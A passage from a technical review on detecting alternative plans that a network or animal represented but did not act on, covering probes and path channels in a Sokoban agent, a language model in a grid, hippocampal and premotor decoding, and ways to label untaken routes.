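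The experiment doesn't show that the network represented the long route before the edit. The researchers' edit supplied the information that the agent should go that way, so a network that had stored nothing about the long route could have worked it out afterward. To find out, the researchers would have to check whether squares on the long route look different from squares on a decoy in the unedited activations.

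The same method can help the agent as well as hinder it. Without extra time, the agent solves none of 200 levels similar to those with the blocked corridor. Bush and colleagues got it to solve levels from this set by adding a direction vector for stepping into the corridor or for pushing the first box out of the way. Here too the edit supplied the missing part of the plan, so the result shows how the network uses such information, not whether the network already had it.

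### One plan replaced, or two plans at once

A network that switches from one route to another may never represent both at the same time. It could form one plan, find a fault in it and overwrite it with the other. To compare the two plans, the network must represent both at once and have some way of choosing between them.

Bush and colleagues report that the agent extends several plans in parallel, but their examples are routes for different boxes, which are parts of one overall plan and can all be carried out. The two boxes with arrows to the same target come closer to showing an abandoned plan, since the agent can't carry out both routes. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do research, has a checklist of findings about emergent planning that lists revising an infeasible route and extending several partial plans in parallel as separate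 items.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* looked for rival plans with probes like these and found no evidence that the network holds two plans at the same time or has a mechanism for comparing them. Its probes read 192 activations per square, from all three layers at once, and are trained on executed moves to predict the same two kinds of direction. On hard levels, the box probe had an F1 score of 86.4% and the agent probe 72.3%. In one level, the box probe first predicts that the fourth box will go down and right, and later predicts the route the agent uses. The paper treats this as some evidence that the network considers more than one plan, but concludes, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by generating several plans and picking the best.

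A later paper on the same trained network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found both by examining the network's memory by hand instead of training a probe. A channel is a map of the board made by taking the same one of the 32 activations at every square, and the network's three layers have 96 channels in total. In 20 of these, a high activation at a square means that a box there will go in a particular direction. Another 10 do the same for the agent, and a further 29 combine several directions. These 59 are called the path channels, and a researcher can read a plan directly from them.

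Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes for a box, one going down then right, the other right then down. Within the first step, both routes are visible in the path channels, with similar activations at the square where the box stands. The weights connecting the "down" and "right" channels make each suppress the other. Over the next two steps, the difference in activation grows until the slightly stronger route switches the other off. When the researchers set those weights to zero, both routes stayed active. So the network can hold two plans at once, and the suppression between channels reduces them to one.

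The earlier probes were poorly suited to detecting this. At the box's square, the two routes go in different directions, and a probe that assigns one class per square can report only one of them, even though the separate channels for "down" and "right" can both be high. The earlier paper also excluded the first five steps of every episode from its probe data because the plan is still forming then. In the two-route level, the choice between routes is settled by the end of those steps.

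In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partial routes already written into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each was two squares short of the target, the longer route won. When they left the longer route three squares short and changed nothing else, the shorter route won. How complete each route is can therefore decide the outcome. By the definition used here, the network considered the longer route, although the researchers put it there. The result also suggests that short routes usually win because they are usually complete first, not because the network compares lengths.

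Taufeeque and colleagues also traced how the network abandons a route it has found on its own. In a 20 by 20 level, a path growing backwards from the target goes straight on at a junction and runs into a wall. The wall produces negative activations, which spread back along the path and weaken it until the other branch at the junction grows. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad branch and the plan went through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to collapse next to a square with negative activations. Making those activations positive prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in the channels for moves more than about ten steps away, and in 48.9% in the channels for nearer moves. Competition between directions also produces negative activations in the nearer channels, which may explain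 the lower figure.

### What reading the channels directly avoids

Reading a path channel requires no training labels, so the method is not trained to output NEVER for a rejected route. However, Taufeeque and colleagues still used executed moves to check their interpretation of each channel, by testing how well it predicts the moves the agent or a box goes on to make. They used the same kind of test to pick out the channels automatically in four other networks. A channel that was active only for rejected plans would fail this test. There may be no such channel, but 21 of the 96 channels have no clear interpretation.

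They also tried to reproduce each channel's activations from the contents of the board and the agent's future moves. For the channels that track boxes, the correlation between the reproduced and actual activations was 66.4%, compared with less than 20% when they used the board alone. They call these figures lower bounds, and one reason they give is that the channels also represent rejected plans, which a list of future moves doesn't contain.

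The labels can even miss part of a plan that the agent carries out. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the Box Push Direction label records only the first push. Taufeeque and colleagues found the second push represented in a separate set of long-term channels, well before the first had happened.

The channels are only slightly better than a good probe for changing what the agent does. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the box channels to make the agent take a different action and succeeded in 86.3% of cases, against 82.5% with the box probe from the earlier paper, and the margins of error overlap. The gap is much larger for the agent's own movements, at 53.2% against 20.7%. The researchers argue that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. That fits the agent probe well, but the box probe seems to capture most of what matters even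 though it was trained only on executed moves.

### Plans in a language model that walks through a grid

Researchers have since tried to decode plans from language models. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal one move at a time. The model writes out its reasoning before each move. The researchers recorded the model's activations just before and just after this reasoning, and trained a probe on them to predict the next ten moves.

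The plan probe's labels are the moves the agent executed. The researchers use optimal paths to judge how well the agent navigates, but they don't use them for the plan probe. Each training example therefore has one route, and its label omits any alternative the model considered in its reasoning.

The probe is a small transformer that outputs all ten moves at once, so it can't use its earlier answers to guess later ones. Arghal and colleagues score it by how often its first $N$ moves all match the agent's. With activations from after the reasoning, their best probe got the first move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before the reasoning. For five moves or more, activations from before the reasoning did better, but they scored only 7.3% for five moves and 3.8% for seven. They suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the wider route towards the next move.

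Random guessing among four directions would get five moves right 0.1% of the time, but this baseline is easy to beat because a route through a grid often repeats the same move. Comparing probe sizes gives a better argument that the probe isn't simply solving the maze itself. If it were, larger probes should do better, but the four-layer version didn't consistently beat the two-layer one.

Low scores for long routes are also weak evidence that the model has no long plan. In an open grid, 20 shortest routes lead to a goal three squares to the right and three down, and the probe gets full credit only for the one the agent took. If the activations represented two of these routes equally well, a probe trained on executed moves would have to split its probability between them, and its results would look like those of a probe that had found half a plan. Randomness in the model's output adds to the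 problem, because two runs from the same position on the same grid have identical activations before the reasoning starts but can end in different moves, and no probe could predict both.

Arghal and colleagues also ran preliminary patching tests, using grids with the agent or the goal moved. Patching a single layer at the positions their probes read had no effect on the model's moves. They changed its behaviour only by patching all layers at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the move. Researchers could steer the Sokoban agent using directions found by probes, but there is so far no such evidence that the language model uses the plan information where the probe reads it, even for the route it takes.

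## How have neuroscientists decoded options an animal did not take?

A rat's movements through a maze, like an agent's moves, show only the options it took. To decode the others, neuroscientists train a classifier on labels from one situation and apply it in another. They call this classifier a decoder. It does the same job as a probe, but it reads the firing of recorded brain cells instead of a network's activations. In one design, they train the decoder on the animal's location as it moves around, then apply it as the animal approaches a junction. In the other, they train it on trials with a single option and apply it to trials with two.

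### Decoders trained on where the animal is

The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, which each fire mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded groups of these cells while rats ran through two mazes for food. Johnson (2008), in *On the use of cognitive maps*, describes both mazes. One had four T-shaped junctions in a row, with food on only one side in each session, so the rats had to learn which side by trial and error. The other had a single junction, and a tone on the way there signalled which side had food.

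The decoder uses Bayes' rule. For each place $x$ in the maze,

$$P(x \mid \text{spikes}) = c \, P(\text{spikes} \mid x) \, P(x),$$

where $P(\text{spikes} \mid x)$ comes from the training data, $P(x)$ is the probability of each place before the decoder sees any spikes, and $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose three cells each fire about ten times a second when the rat is in the right-hand arm and once a second when it is at the junction. In a window of 20 milliseconds, one spike from one of these cells is about eight times as likely if the rat is in the right-hand arm. If all three cells fire once in the same window, the factors multiply to about 580. The decoder then reports the right-hand arm even if the rat is standing at the junction.

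Johnson and Redish studied rats during vicarious trial and error, a behaviour in which a rat stops at a junction and looks back and forth. During these pauses, the decoded position swept ahead of the rat and down the available arms. In one example, this happened mostly between 120 and 280 milliseconds into the recording shown. Sion, who cites the experiment as a motivation for studying language models, notes that the sweep sometimes went along one route and then another.

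The training labels contain a mild version of the error in chosen-only labels. While the rat stands at the junction, every spike counts as a junction spike, including those from cells representing the right-hand arm. In the example above, the one spike a second at the junction might come entirely from moments when cells are representing that arm. This mislabeling makes the decoder less sensitive, but it still works because the same cells fire far more often when the rat is in the right-hand arm. Johnson found that some apparent noise in the cells' firing coherently represented somewhere else in the maze.

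### Two possible futures in alternation

Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, found that rats don't have to pause for the hippocampus to represent possible future paths. The rats earned milk in a W-shaped maze by alternating between the left and right arms, returning to the centre arm in between. The researchers trained a decoder on each rat's actual position during about 15 minutes of running, then examined the positions it decoded as the rat came up the centre arm.

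Activity in the hippocampus rises and falls about eight times a second, in a pattern called the theta rhythm. At times the decoded position switched arms with every cycle, staying in each arm for about 125 milliseconds. Kay and colleagues counted a run of at least four alternating cycles as constant cycling, and found 141 such runs in seven rats. When they shuffled the order of the cycles 10,000 times, only 0.34% of the shuffled versions contained as much cycling as the real data. When they tested each run separately, 93 of the 141 were statistically significant at the 5% level.

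The rat's brain therefore represented the unchosen arm, but there is less evidence that the rat considered it, because the decoded arm did not reliably predict which way the rat would turn. Kay and colleagues point out that single cells were more likely to skip every other cycle just before the choice than on the way back. We would expect this if the alternation fed into the decision, but it is only a correlation.

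Firing that represented the unchosen arm may also have reflected a memory. The rats had to alternate between arms, so on a correct run the unchosen arm was the one they had last visited. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, a later review co-written by some of the same researchers, considers whether such firing reflects past or expected experience and favours a broader reading, that the hippocampus generates hypothetical possibilities. The decoded heading also switched between the rat's direction of movement and the opposite one, which supports this reading. Robinson and Brandon (2021) report in *Skipping ahead* that the prefrontal cortex encodes future paths too, again separated into alternating theta cycles.

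These results don't rule out that the rats represented both arms at once. Kay and colleagues assigned each cycle to whichever arm had the higher probability, so a cycle that represented both arms would have counted as only one.

### The assumption of a shared code

This decoding depends on the brain using the same pattern of activity for thinking about the right-hand arm as for being in it. If the two patterns differ, the decoder may miss the thought. It may also give the wrong place, because its probabilities have to add up to one and some part of the maze will always fit best.

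Nobody can check the assumption directly, since there is no independent record of what the rat was considering, but timing provides some support for it. Over 1,683 passes through the maze, the chosen and unchosen arms both appeared mainly in the second half of the theta cycle, which is also when place cells represent locations ahead on a single path. There is no reason to expect random decoding errors to follow this pattern.

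The smoothness of a sweep is weaker evidence, because a decoder built on the assumption of smooth movement tends to produce smooth output. According to Kay and colleagues, Johnson and Redish's decoder assumed that the represented position moved at roughly 2 to 5 metres a second. Kay and colleagues found alternation with and without this kind of assumption. For artificial agents, the best support so far is that directions learned from squares the Sokoban agent used also worked on squares it would have avoided.

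### Decoders trained on one option at a time

The second design doesn't require the animal to visit anything. In *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex* (2016), Rich and Wallis had monkeys choose between pictures that predicted different rewards. The researchers used trials with only one picture to train a decoder to recognise the picture's value from activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in judging rewards, then applied it to trials with two pictures. Within a single choice, the activity alternated between states associated with the values of the two options, and the pattern of alternation predicted whether the monkey would decide quickly or vacillate. The labels are values, so the decoder can't distinguish two pictures that are worth the same.

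The single-picture trials solve the labelling problem because they contain no rejected picture, so the decoder does not learn to give activity for an unchosen option a score of zero.

Sometimes the brain represents an unchosen option only after the choice. Steiner and Redish (2012), in *The Road Not Taken*, recorded from the same region in rats. When a rat reached a feeding site and found no food, the activity switched to representing the site that would have had food. This activity represents an alternative, but it can't have influenced a choice the rat had already made.

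*Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task* (Dekleva, Kording and Miller, 2018) applied the single-option design to movement. Two monkeys moved a cursor to targets around a circle. On some trials they saw one target from the start. On others they saw two targets on opposite sides of the circle, which disappeared for 250 to 500 milliseconds before a cue showed which was correct. The researchers randomly mixed the two kinds of trial and recorded 108 to 154 cells at once in the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements.

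They reduced the activity to ten numbers and grouped the states from the one-target trials into eight clusters, one for each reach direction. They then scored any new state's proximity to each cluster from 0 to 1. Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores don't have to add up to one, so a state could be close to both targets' clusters. A state far from every cluster gets a low score for all of them, whereas an ordinary classifier might assign a high probability to the nearest one.

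Dekleva and colleagues tested whether the method could detect two plans at once by simulating them from combinations of the cells' responses to single targets. They measured how often an index of dual representation exceeded 0.2, a threshold they chose because the index rarely passed it on one-target trials.

| Activity while the targets were hidden | Monkey C | Monkey M |
|---|---|---|
| One-target trials | 3% | 1% |
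| Two-target trials | 6% | 3% |
| Simulated two-plan activity | 84% | 87% |

The monkeys almost always had one plan at a time. If the cue then showed the other target, they usually switched. The recordings therefore contain many abandoned plans, but the old and new plans appear one after the other. When a monkey reached for the wrong target, it had usually either kept its first plan despite the cue or switched to the correct plan and then back.

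### How averaging can turn one plan into two

Earlier studies had reached the opposite conclusion. The best known is Cisek and Kalaska (2005), *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex*. They used single electrodes and couldn't record enough cells at once to decode a plan on each trial, so they averaged over many trials. In the averages, cells that preferred either target became more active while the monkey waited, as if it were preparing both reaches.

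Cisek and Kalaska tested whether the monkey might instead be guessing one target and switching if it was wrong. Suppose a cell fires 30 times a second when the monkey plans a reach in the cell's preferred direction, 10 times when it plans the opposite reach and 20 times when it plans one at right angles. If the monkey guesses at random, the cell will exceed 20 on about half of the trials where one of the targets is in its preferred direction. If the monkey plans both reaches, the cell can exceed 20 on nearly all of those trials, and the test results favoured this second explanation.

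When Dekleva and colleagues ran this test on their own two-target trials, it also favoured two plans, although their single-trial decoding of the same monkeys showed one. They traced the discrepancy to the monkeys' preferences. They used relabelled one-target trials to simulate a monkey that makes only one plan at a time. The test gave the right answer when the simulated monkey guessed at random, but wrongly indicated two plans when the monkey always started with the same target of each pair.

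The reason is that a cell that prefers the right-hand target then fires at 30 on every left/right trial, even when the cue later points left. Cells that prefer the left-hand target fire at 10 on the same trials and should cancel this out, but the test excludes most of them. It keeps only cells whose preferred direction on one-target trials is close to the axis where they respond most on two-target trials, and left-preferring cells in this situation respond weakly to the left/right pair.

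The real monkeys had such preferences. On average, they started with their favoured target about 75% of the time, and the favourite could change between sessions.

This doesn't prove that Cisek and Kalaska's monkeys did the same. Dekleva and colleagues acknowledge that their task demanded less memory and had loose time limits, which may have encouraged a simpler strategy. They also acknowledge that two plans might appear together after much more training. Their method could also miss preparation that doesn't resemble preparation for any single reach. Readiness to go either way might be far from both clusters, and the method would then count it as a weak plan or no plan.

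### A single-option design for Sokoban

None of the Sokoban studies discussed so far trained its probes on one option at a time, so the following is a proposal, though it may have precedents elsewhere. A researcher would build levels in which a box can reach its target by a left-hand or a right-hand route, then copy each level twice, walling off the left-hand route in one copy and the right-hand route in the other. The agent would play these copies, and the researcher would train one yes/no probe for each route on the agent's activations. The researcher would then apply both probes to levels with both routes open. Sion warns against assuming that artificial networks share the mechanism behind the hippocampal sweeps. This proposal borrows only the way of obtaining labels.

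The labels would still come from executed moves, but the training set would contain no open routes that the agent had rejected, so training would not push the scores of rejected routes to zero. The probe might still learn to detect only selection, as in the earlier two-feature example, and miss a route that the agent had considered. The decoding in monkeys has the same limit, since it would not have detected a target that a monkey weighed without preparing a reach.

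In training, the agent uses the left-hand route exactly when there is a wall on the right, so the probe might learn to detect the wall instead. To check for this, the researcher could add similar walls that block nothing and train a matching probe on the raw board. A probe might also respond to any open corridor, so the test levels should include decoy routes that are open but lead to nothing the agent needs.

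Dekleva and colleagues' warning about averages also applies here. If the agent represents only the left-hand route in half of the levels and only the right-hand route in the other half, both probes will average a middling score. The researcher should therefore count how often both scores are high at the same tick of the same level, and keep the scores in tick order in case the agent alternates between the routes.

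Such a count means little unless the probes can detect two routes when both are present, which is easier to check in Sokoban than in a monkey. The researcher could average the activations from the two walled-off copies of a level, as in one of Dekleva and colleagues' simulations. A more realistic check would use the network that Taufeeque and colleagues altered so that two equally good routes both stayed active. If the probes found only one route there, the researcher could not use them to decide whether the unaltered network ever represents two.

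## How can labels be made for alternatives that never happened?

The single-option design for Sokoban takes its labels from moves the agent made, but researchers can label routes the agent never took. They can have a solver list every route through a small environment, force the agent onto a route it didn't choose, or run the agent many times from the same state and count the outcomes. Each method gives a different kind of label, and none of the labels shows that the agent considered the route.

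One small example can illustrate both the solver and the forced move. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained language models to find paths between numbered nodes. The prompt lists the connections as pairs in random order, and the model answers with a route from node 1 to node 2. Their simplified prompt "19, 72, 95, 13, 37, 52" contains two routes, 1–9–5–2 and 1–3–7–2. Their full dataset also has dead ends, so we add the connections 1–4, 4–8 and 8–6, which lead to a dead end at node 6. Suppose the model answers 1–9–5–2.

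### Listing every route with a solver

1. Build levels small enough for a program to follow every route to its end.
2. Run the agent on each level and store its activations from before the first move.
3. Have the program list the routes and record where each one leads.
4. Mark the route the agent took as chosen, and label the others by where they lead.

In the example, the program determines that 1–3–7–2 reaches the goal and 1–4–8–6 doesn't. It doesn't use the model, so these labels would be the same for any agent. They identify the available alternatives but contain no information about what the agent represents.

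Sion uses small graphs with two branches and a reward at the end of each. One program works out the better first move and every state on both branches, and a second program checks the results. Each graph comes in 16 versions, some of which change the unchosen branch while leaving the best move the same. Sion keeps all versions of a graph together in either the training or the test data, so that a probe can't memorise a graph in training and recognise a near-copy in the test.

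A solver can also record how a route fails. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) labels candidate Sokoban plans as solved, unfinished when the moves run out, or deadlocked. It does this with breadth-first search, which checks every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on. It also scans expert solutions for moments when the expert's push keeps the level solvable but another legal push would make it unsolvable. The paper uses these labels to train a model to compare imagined futures. The labels would also suit a study of probes, because a competent agent should reject a push that makes the level unsolvable.

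The method works only in small environments. An 8 by 8 Sokoban board with no inner walls, four boxes and one player has about 38 million arrangements, which a computer can search. Chess has far too many, so researchers must use lines of play from an engine, which are a fourth source of labels.

### Forcing the first move

1. Run the agent up to the choice. Save its activations, the state of the environment and the agent's memory, if it has one.
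2. Make the first move of an unchosen route on the agent's behalf.
3. Let the agent choose its own moves from there for a fixed number of steps, and record them.
4. Restore the saved state and let the agent continue with the move it preferred.
5. Attach the recorded continuation, as a label, to the activations saved in step 1.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, used forced moves to show people what a simulated car would have done after a different action, such as changing lanes. They forced the action the agent rated second best and followed the car for seven steps. With too few steps, the outcomes of the chosen and forced actions look alike, and with too many, the later events have little to do with the original choice.

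In the path-finding example, the researcher would write "1 3" as the start of the answer and let the model finish it. The model would probably add 7 and 2, matching the solver's answer. If the researcher wrote "1 4" instead, the model might add 8 and 2, even though they are not connected, because every answer in its training data ended in 2. The researcher would label each start with what the model does, including any mistakes.

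The two methods can disagree even about a route that leads to the exit. Suppose a researcher forces an agent with a memory to take one step to the right at the junction. Its memory may still contain a plan for going left, and it may turn around. The solver would label the right-hand path as leading to the exit, while the label from the forced step would record that the agent turns back.

A forced continuation shows what the agent would do if it had to start that way, but it doesn't show that the agent considered doing so. Once the 3 is in the text, the model runs its layers again with the list of connections still in its context, so it can find node 7 then even if it computed nothing about the path 1–3–7–2 before it answered.

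Amitai and colleagues describe their method as showing courses of action "that an agent considers", although they don't examine the network's activations. For their agents the word is partly justified. The network estimates a value for every action,

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_{t+1} \,\middle|\, s, a\right],$$

which is the total future reward it expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards counting for less if $\gamma$ is below 1. The agent takes the action with the highest value, so a high enough value for the second-best action would have changed the choice. But the network needn't have represented the seven steps that the researchers show people.

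A forced move can also put the agent in a situation it would rarely reach on its own. *RACCER* (2023) describes an agent that would have gone to a door if it had picked up a red key. This explanation is misleading if the agent prefers blue keys, so *RACCER* favours sequences that are likely under the agent's own policy. A researcher who studies rejected moves can't select them this way, because the agent seldom or never plays them. There is some evidence that the problem matters for language models. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that in decision-making tasks, artificial edits to a model's reasoning had small and unstable effects compared with alternatives sampled from the model itself.

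### Chosen routes, valid alternatives and decoys

The labels for the example prompt might look like this, with made-up results in the last column.

| Route | Class | Executed-move label | Solver's label | Continuation after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9–5–2 | Chosen | 1 | Reaches the goal | 5, 2 |
| 1–3–7–2 | Valid alternative | 0 | Reaches the goal | 7, 2 |
| 1–4–8–6 | Decoy | 0 | Dead end | 8, 2 |

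All three rows have the same activations, because the model read only one prompt. The probe therefore needs the route as a second input, as in the bilinear probes described earlier. The last two rows have the same label when labels come from executed moves, but different labels when they come from the solver.

Without decoys, every route in the table would reach the goal, and a probe could fit the solver's labels by always predicting yes. Decoys also help control for the information about every route that the activations contain simply because the model has read the prompt. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) found that a linear decoder could reconstruct an entire maze from the activations of a single token. Anyone with the reconstructed maze could trace a valid route through it, whether or not the network had done so. But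 the decoy is in the prompt too, so if the network had only stored the connections, a simple probe should find the decoy about as easily as the valid alternative.

This works only if the decoys match the alternatives in length and frequency, since the probe might otherwise learn those differences. Researchers still need to compare the probe with one trained on the raw input. A probe might also identify the alternative by elimination if it can detect which route the model chose.

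A dead end that starts at node 1 may not be a good decoy. A model that works backwards from the goal never encounters 1–4–8–6, but one that searches forwards may follow it to node 6 and then reject it, which would make it a considered alternative. A chain of nodes connected to neither the start nor the goal would be a safer decoy.

### Measuring information about the unchosen route

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared valid alternatives with decoys. They trained models with the same architecture as the smallest GPT-3 on 16 million examples of each task. The short task has two intermediate nodes per route, as in the example, and the long task has four. Every level has two correct routes, which share only the start and goal nodes, and at least one dead end of the same length. The researchers added side branches as clutter and shuffled the node numbers so that a node's position can't be inferred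 from its number.

They didn't train a probe to recognise routes. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

If $A$ and $B$ are independent, it is 0. If each has two equally common values and they always match, it is 1 bit.

To estimate the probabilities, a researcher counts how often each pair of values occurs. That is impossible with raw activations, because a prompt in the short task produces about 590,000 numbers and the same set hardly ever occurs twice. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore compress the activations with a vector-quantized variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE. This network replaces its input with one entry from a fixed list of codes, then tries to rebuild the input from that entry. The measurement has five steps:

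1. Freeze the language model and collect its activations for the whole prompt, from the layers before the last.
2. Compress them into one of 256 codes, $Z_H$.
3. Encode the routes. In the short task, another VQ-VAE gives each route one of 512 codes. In the long task, the researchers use the node numbers directly and average the results over the route.
4. Take the prompts the model answered correctly, and calculate the mutual information between $Z_H$ and the correct route it didn't give, $Z_{\text{alt}}$. Do the same for the dead end, $Z_{\text{decoy}}$.
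5. Divide the first result by the second:

$$\frac{I(Z_H; Z_{\text{alt}})}{I(Z_H; Z_{\text{decoy}})}.$$

A ratio above 1 means the compressed activations share more information with the unchosen correct route than with the dead end. The researchers tested models trained in the usual way, to predict the next token, and models trained to predict two tokens at a time.

| Training | Ratio, short task | Accuracy, short task | Ratio, long task | Accuracy, long task |
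|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 0.92 | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Two tokens | 6.29 | 0.88 | 1.82 | 0.85 |

All four ratios are above 1, so the activations carry information that favours the route the model didn't give. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues interpret the lower ratios in the long task as a sign that this information weakens as routes get longer. But they encoded the routes differently in the two tasks, so the fall from 7.60 to 1.45 doesn't measure how much the information weakens.

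The ratio can also be high when the prompt's code contains little information about the alternative. Suppose we could use the code to guess a two-valued fact about the alternative correctly 55% of the time, and the same kind of fact about the decoy 52% of the time. Both rates are close to chance, yet the ratio would be about 6. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues make no claims about absolute amounts of information, because compression discards so much. In the short task, the error in the rebuilt activations was about 75% of the size of the activations. In tests on artificial data with known mutual information, though, their method ranked the cases correctly.

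The high ratio in the short task may have a simpler explanation than a stored route. In these levels the goal connects to only two nodes, the last intermediate nodes of the two correct routes (5 and 7 in the example). A model that had only looked up the goal's neighbours would have information about one of the two intermediate nodes on the unchosen route and none on the dead end. In the long task, it would have information about only one node in four, which might partly explain the lower ratio. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that the activations contained more information about the second intermediate node of the model's answer than about the first, and they suggest that the model works backwards from the goal. A decoy that connects to the goal but not to the start would test the simpler explanation.

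### The case against trained probes

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues give several reasons for avoiding probes. One is the familiar risk that the probe does the computation itself. Another is that a probe's error depends on how hard the target is to predict, as well as on how much information the activations have about it. In their example, adapted here to whole numbers, let $X$ be a random number from 1 to 10, let $Y_1$ always be 0, and let $Y_2$ equal $X$ half of the time and 0 otherwise. A probe that reads $X$ predicts $Y_1$ perfectly, although the two share no information. It makes many errors on $Y_2$, which shares about 1.66 bits with $X$. Comparing only the errors would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that $X$ shares more information with $Y_1$ than with $Y_2$.

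They object to one probe-based information measure for a similar reason. Multiplying the target by 10 can raise the measure a hundredfold, although the information hasn't changed. They also trained probes on an artificial grammar task. The probes were clearly better than chance only for the very next token, while mutual information fell steadily with distance.

These are good reasons not to compare raw probe errors across different targets, but weaker reasons to avoid probes here. Valid alternatives and matched decoys are about equally hard to predict, so a researcher can compare a probe's accuracy on the two, and rescaling doesn't affect accuracy. The grammar probes also had to read the activations of every layer and position at once, which is much harder than reading the 32 activations at one square of a Sokoban agent's memory.

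Compression could erase a faint trace of a rejected route, because the VQ-VAE is a trained network too and keeps whatever helps it rebuild the activations. A ratio near 1 would therefore be poor evidence that the model had ignored the alternative. The method also gives only averages over many prompts, whereas a probe can give a result for a single maze.

### Why a high ratio doesn't show that the alternative was used

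Mutual information is symmetric and does not measure causation. The model could compute both routes while it reads the prompt, then follow one without comparing them. Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?* found a similar gap between the information a model contains and the information it uses, in language models that complete rhyming couplets. Information about the coming rhyme was readable in all three model families they studied, but activation patching indicated that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on it.

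The training also encourages these models to represent both routes, because any valid shortest path can serve as the training answer. If the answers are split evenly between the two routes, the best prediction after "1" in the example is 50% for node 9 and 50% for node 3. The result therefore concerns an unchosen route that is as good as the chosen one. It doesn't show whether the model keeps information about a route it has found to be worse. Sion's graphs, where one branch has the higher reward, are better suited to that question.

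### Counting outcomes over many runs

1. Run the model up to the point of interest and store its activations.
2. Sample many continuations from exactly that point, with the model's normal randomness.
3. Record how each one ends, for example with which final answer.
4. Use the proportions as the label, and train the probe to predict all of them.

If an agent always plays its top move in a game without chance, every continuation is the same and this method reproduces the chosen-only label. The method is useful for agents that make random choices, as language models usually do. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) separates properties of the current run, such as whether its answer will be correct, from properties of the whole distribution of possible reruns. The proportions are properties of that distribution.

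A proportion of 0.4 estimates the chance that the model will end up with that answer. For a single move, this is the product from earlier, the chance that the model considers the move times the chance that it then selects it. Sampling estimates this product much better than one executed move does, but it doesn't estimate the two chances separately.

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, trained probes on labels of this kind. They used a method from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), which resamples a model's answer from each token onwards and tracks how the proportions change. Their model, Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, reasoned step by step through ten algebra questions with multiple-choice answers. At each token, a linear probe read the activations and predicted the proportions of the final answers. The researchers scored it by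 the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(o \,\|\, q) = \sum_k o_k \log \frac{o_k}{q_k},$$

where $o_k$ is the sampled proportion for answer $k$ and $q_k$ is the probe's prediction. It is 0 for a perfect prediction.

The words written so far also give clues about the final answer, so Zur and colleagues trained a second probe on the activations of a different model, Gemma-2 2B Instruct, as it read the same text. At layer 8, the divergence was 0.11 with Llama's activations and 0.19 with Gemma's. If two answers were truly split 50/50, predictions of about 72/28 and 78/22 would give these divergences. Always predicting equal proportions gave a divergence of 1.53.

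The text alone can therefore account for most of the probe's success, and the evidence for something private to Llama is the gap between 0.11 and 0.19. That gap is based on only ten questions, and Gemma, the smaller model, may represent the text less well. The researchers tested the probes on held-out tokens rather than held-out questions, so a probe could do well partly by identifying where a token falls in an answer it was trained on, although this should help both probes.

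Zur and colleagues also tested whether the proportions predict how easily they could change the model's answer. In one question, the correct answer is a 3% profit, but the model writes "loss" partway through and ends with a 3% loss. They steered the model toward the correct answer by adding a vector associated with it to the activations. This often worked before the word "loss" but almost never after it. Over four questions, the success of steering toward an answer had an average correlation of 0.64 with that answer's original proportion, on logarithmic scales, so answers that were more common in reruns were generally easier to bring about. After "loss", however, the vector also has to overcome the text already written, so its failure doesn't show that the activations no longer represented the correct answer.

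Sampling takes a lot of compute. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) generated 1.77 billion tokens to study two models on 100 questions. It confirmed that the error in an estimated proportion shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. For a true proportion of 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 samples and 3.5 with 200. The paper also found that the proportions stay nearly level for long stretches and then change suddenly, sometimes at a single token. Pooling samples from neighbouring positions within a level stretch made 30 samples about as informative as 100, but it didn't help at the largest sudden changes, where someone studying choices most needs accurate labels.

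Rare outcomes need many samples, whatever the smoothing method. If a model gives some answer 2% of the time, there is a 67% chance that none of 20 samples will include it. The label would then be 0, the same as for an answer the model never gives.

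## Can a chess engine supply labels for lines the network did not play?

Chess has too many positions for a solver to follow every line to its end, but an engine can list several strong lines from any position, including ones a network would not play. Researchers can use these lines as labels for good alternatives, but the labels don't identify which alternatives the network considered. The best evidence about unplayed lines comes from puzzles that Leela gets wrong even though its middle layers favour the right move. There, a probe can often read how the unplayed line would have continued.

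### Puzzles that the network solves

Jenner and colleagues trained a bilinear probe on puzzle solutions. It uses the square where the first move lands to predict where the third will land. After layer 12, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

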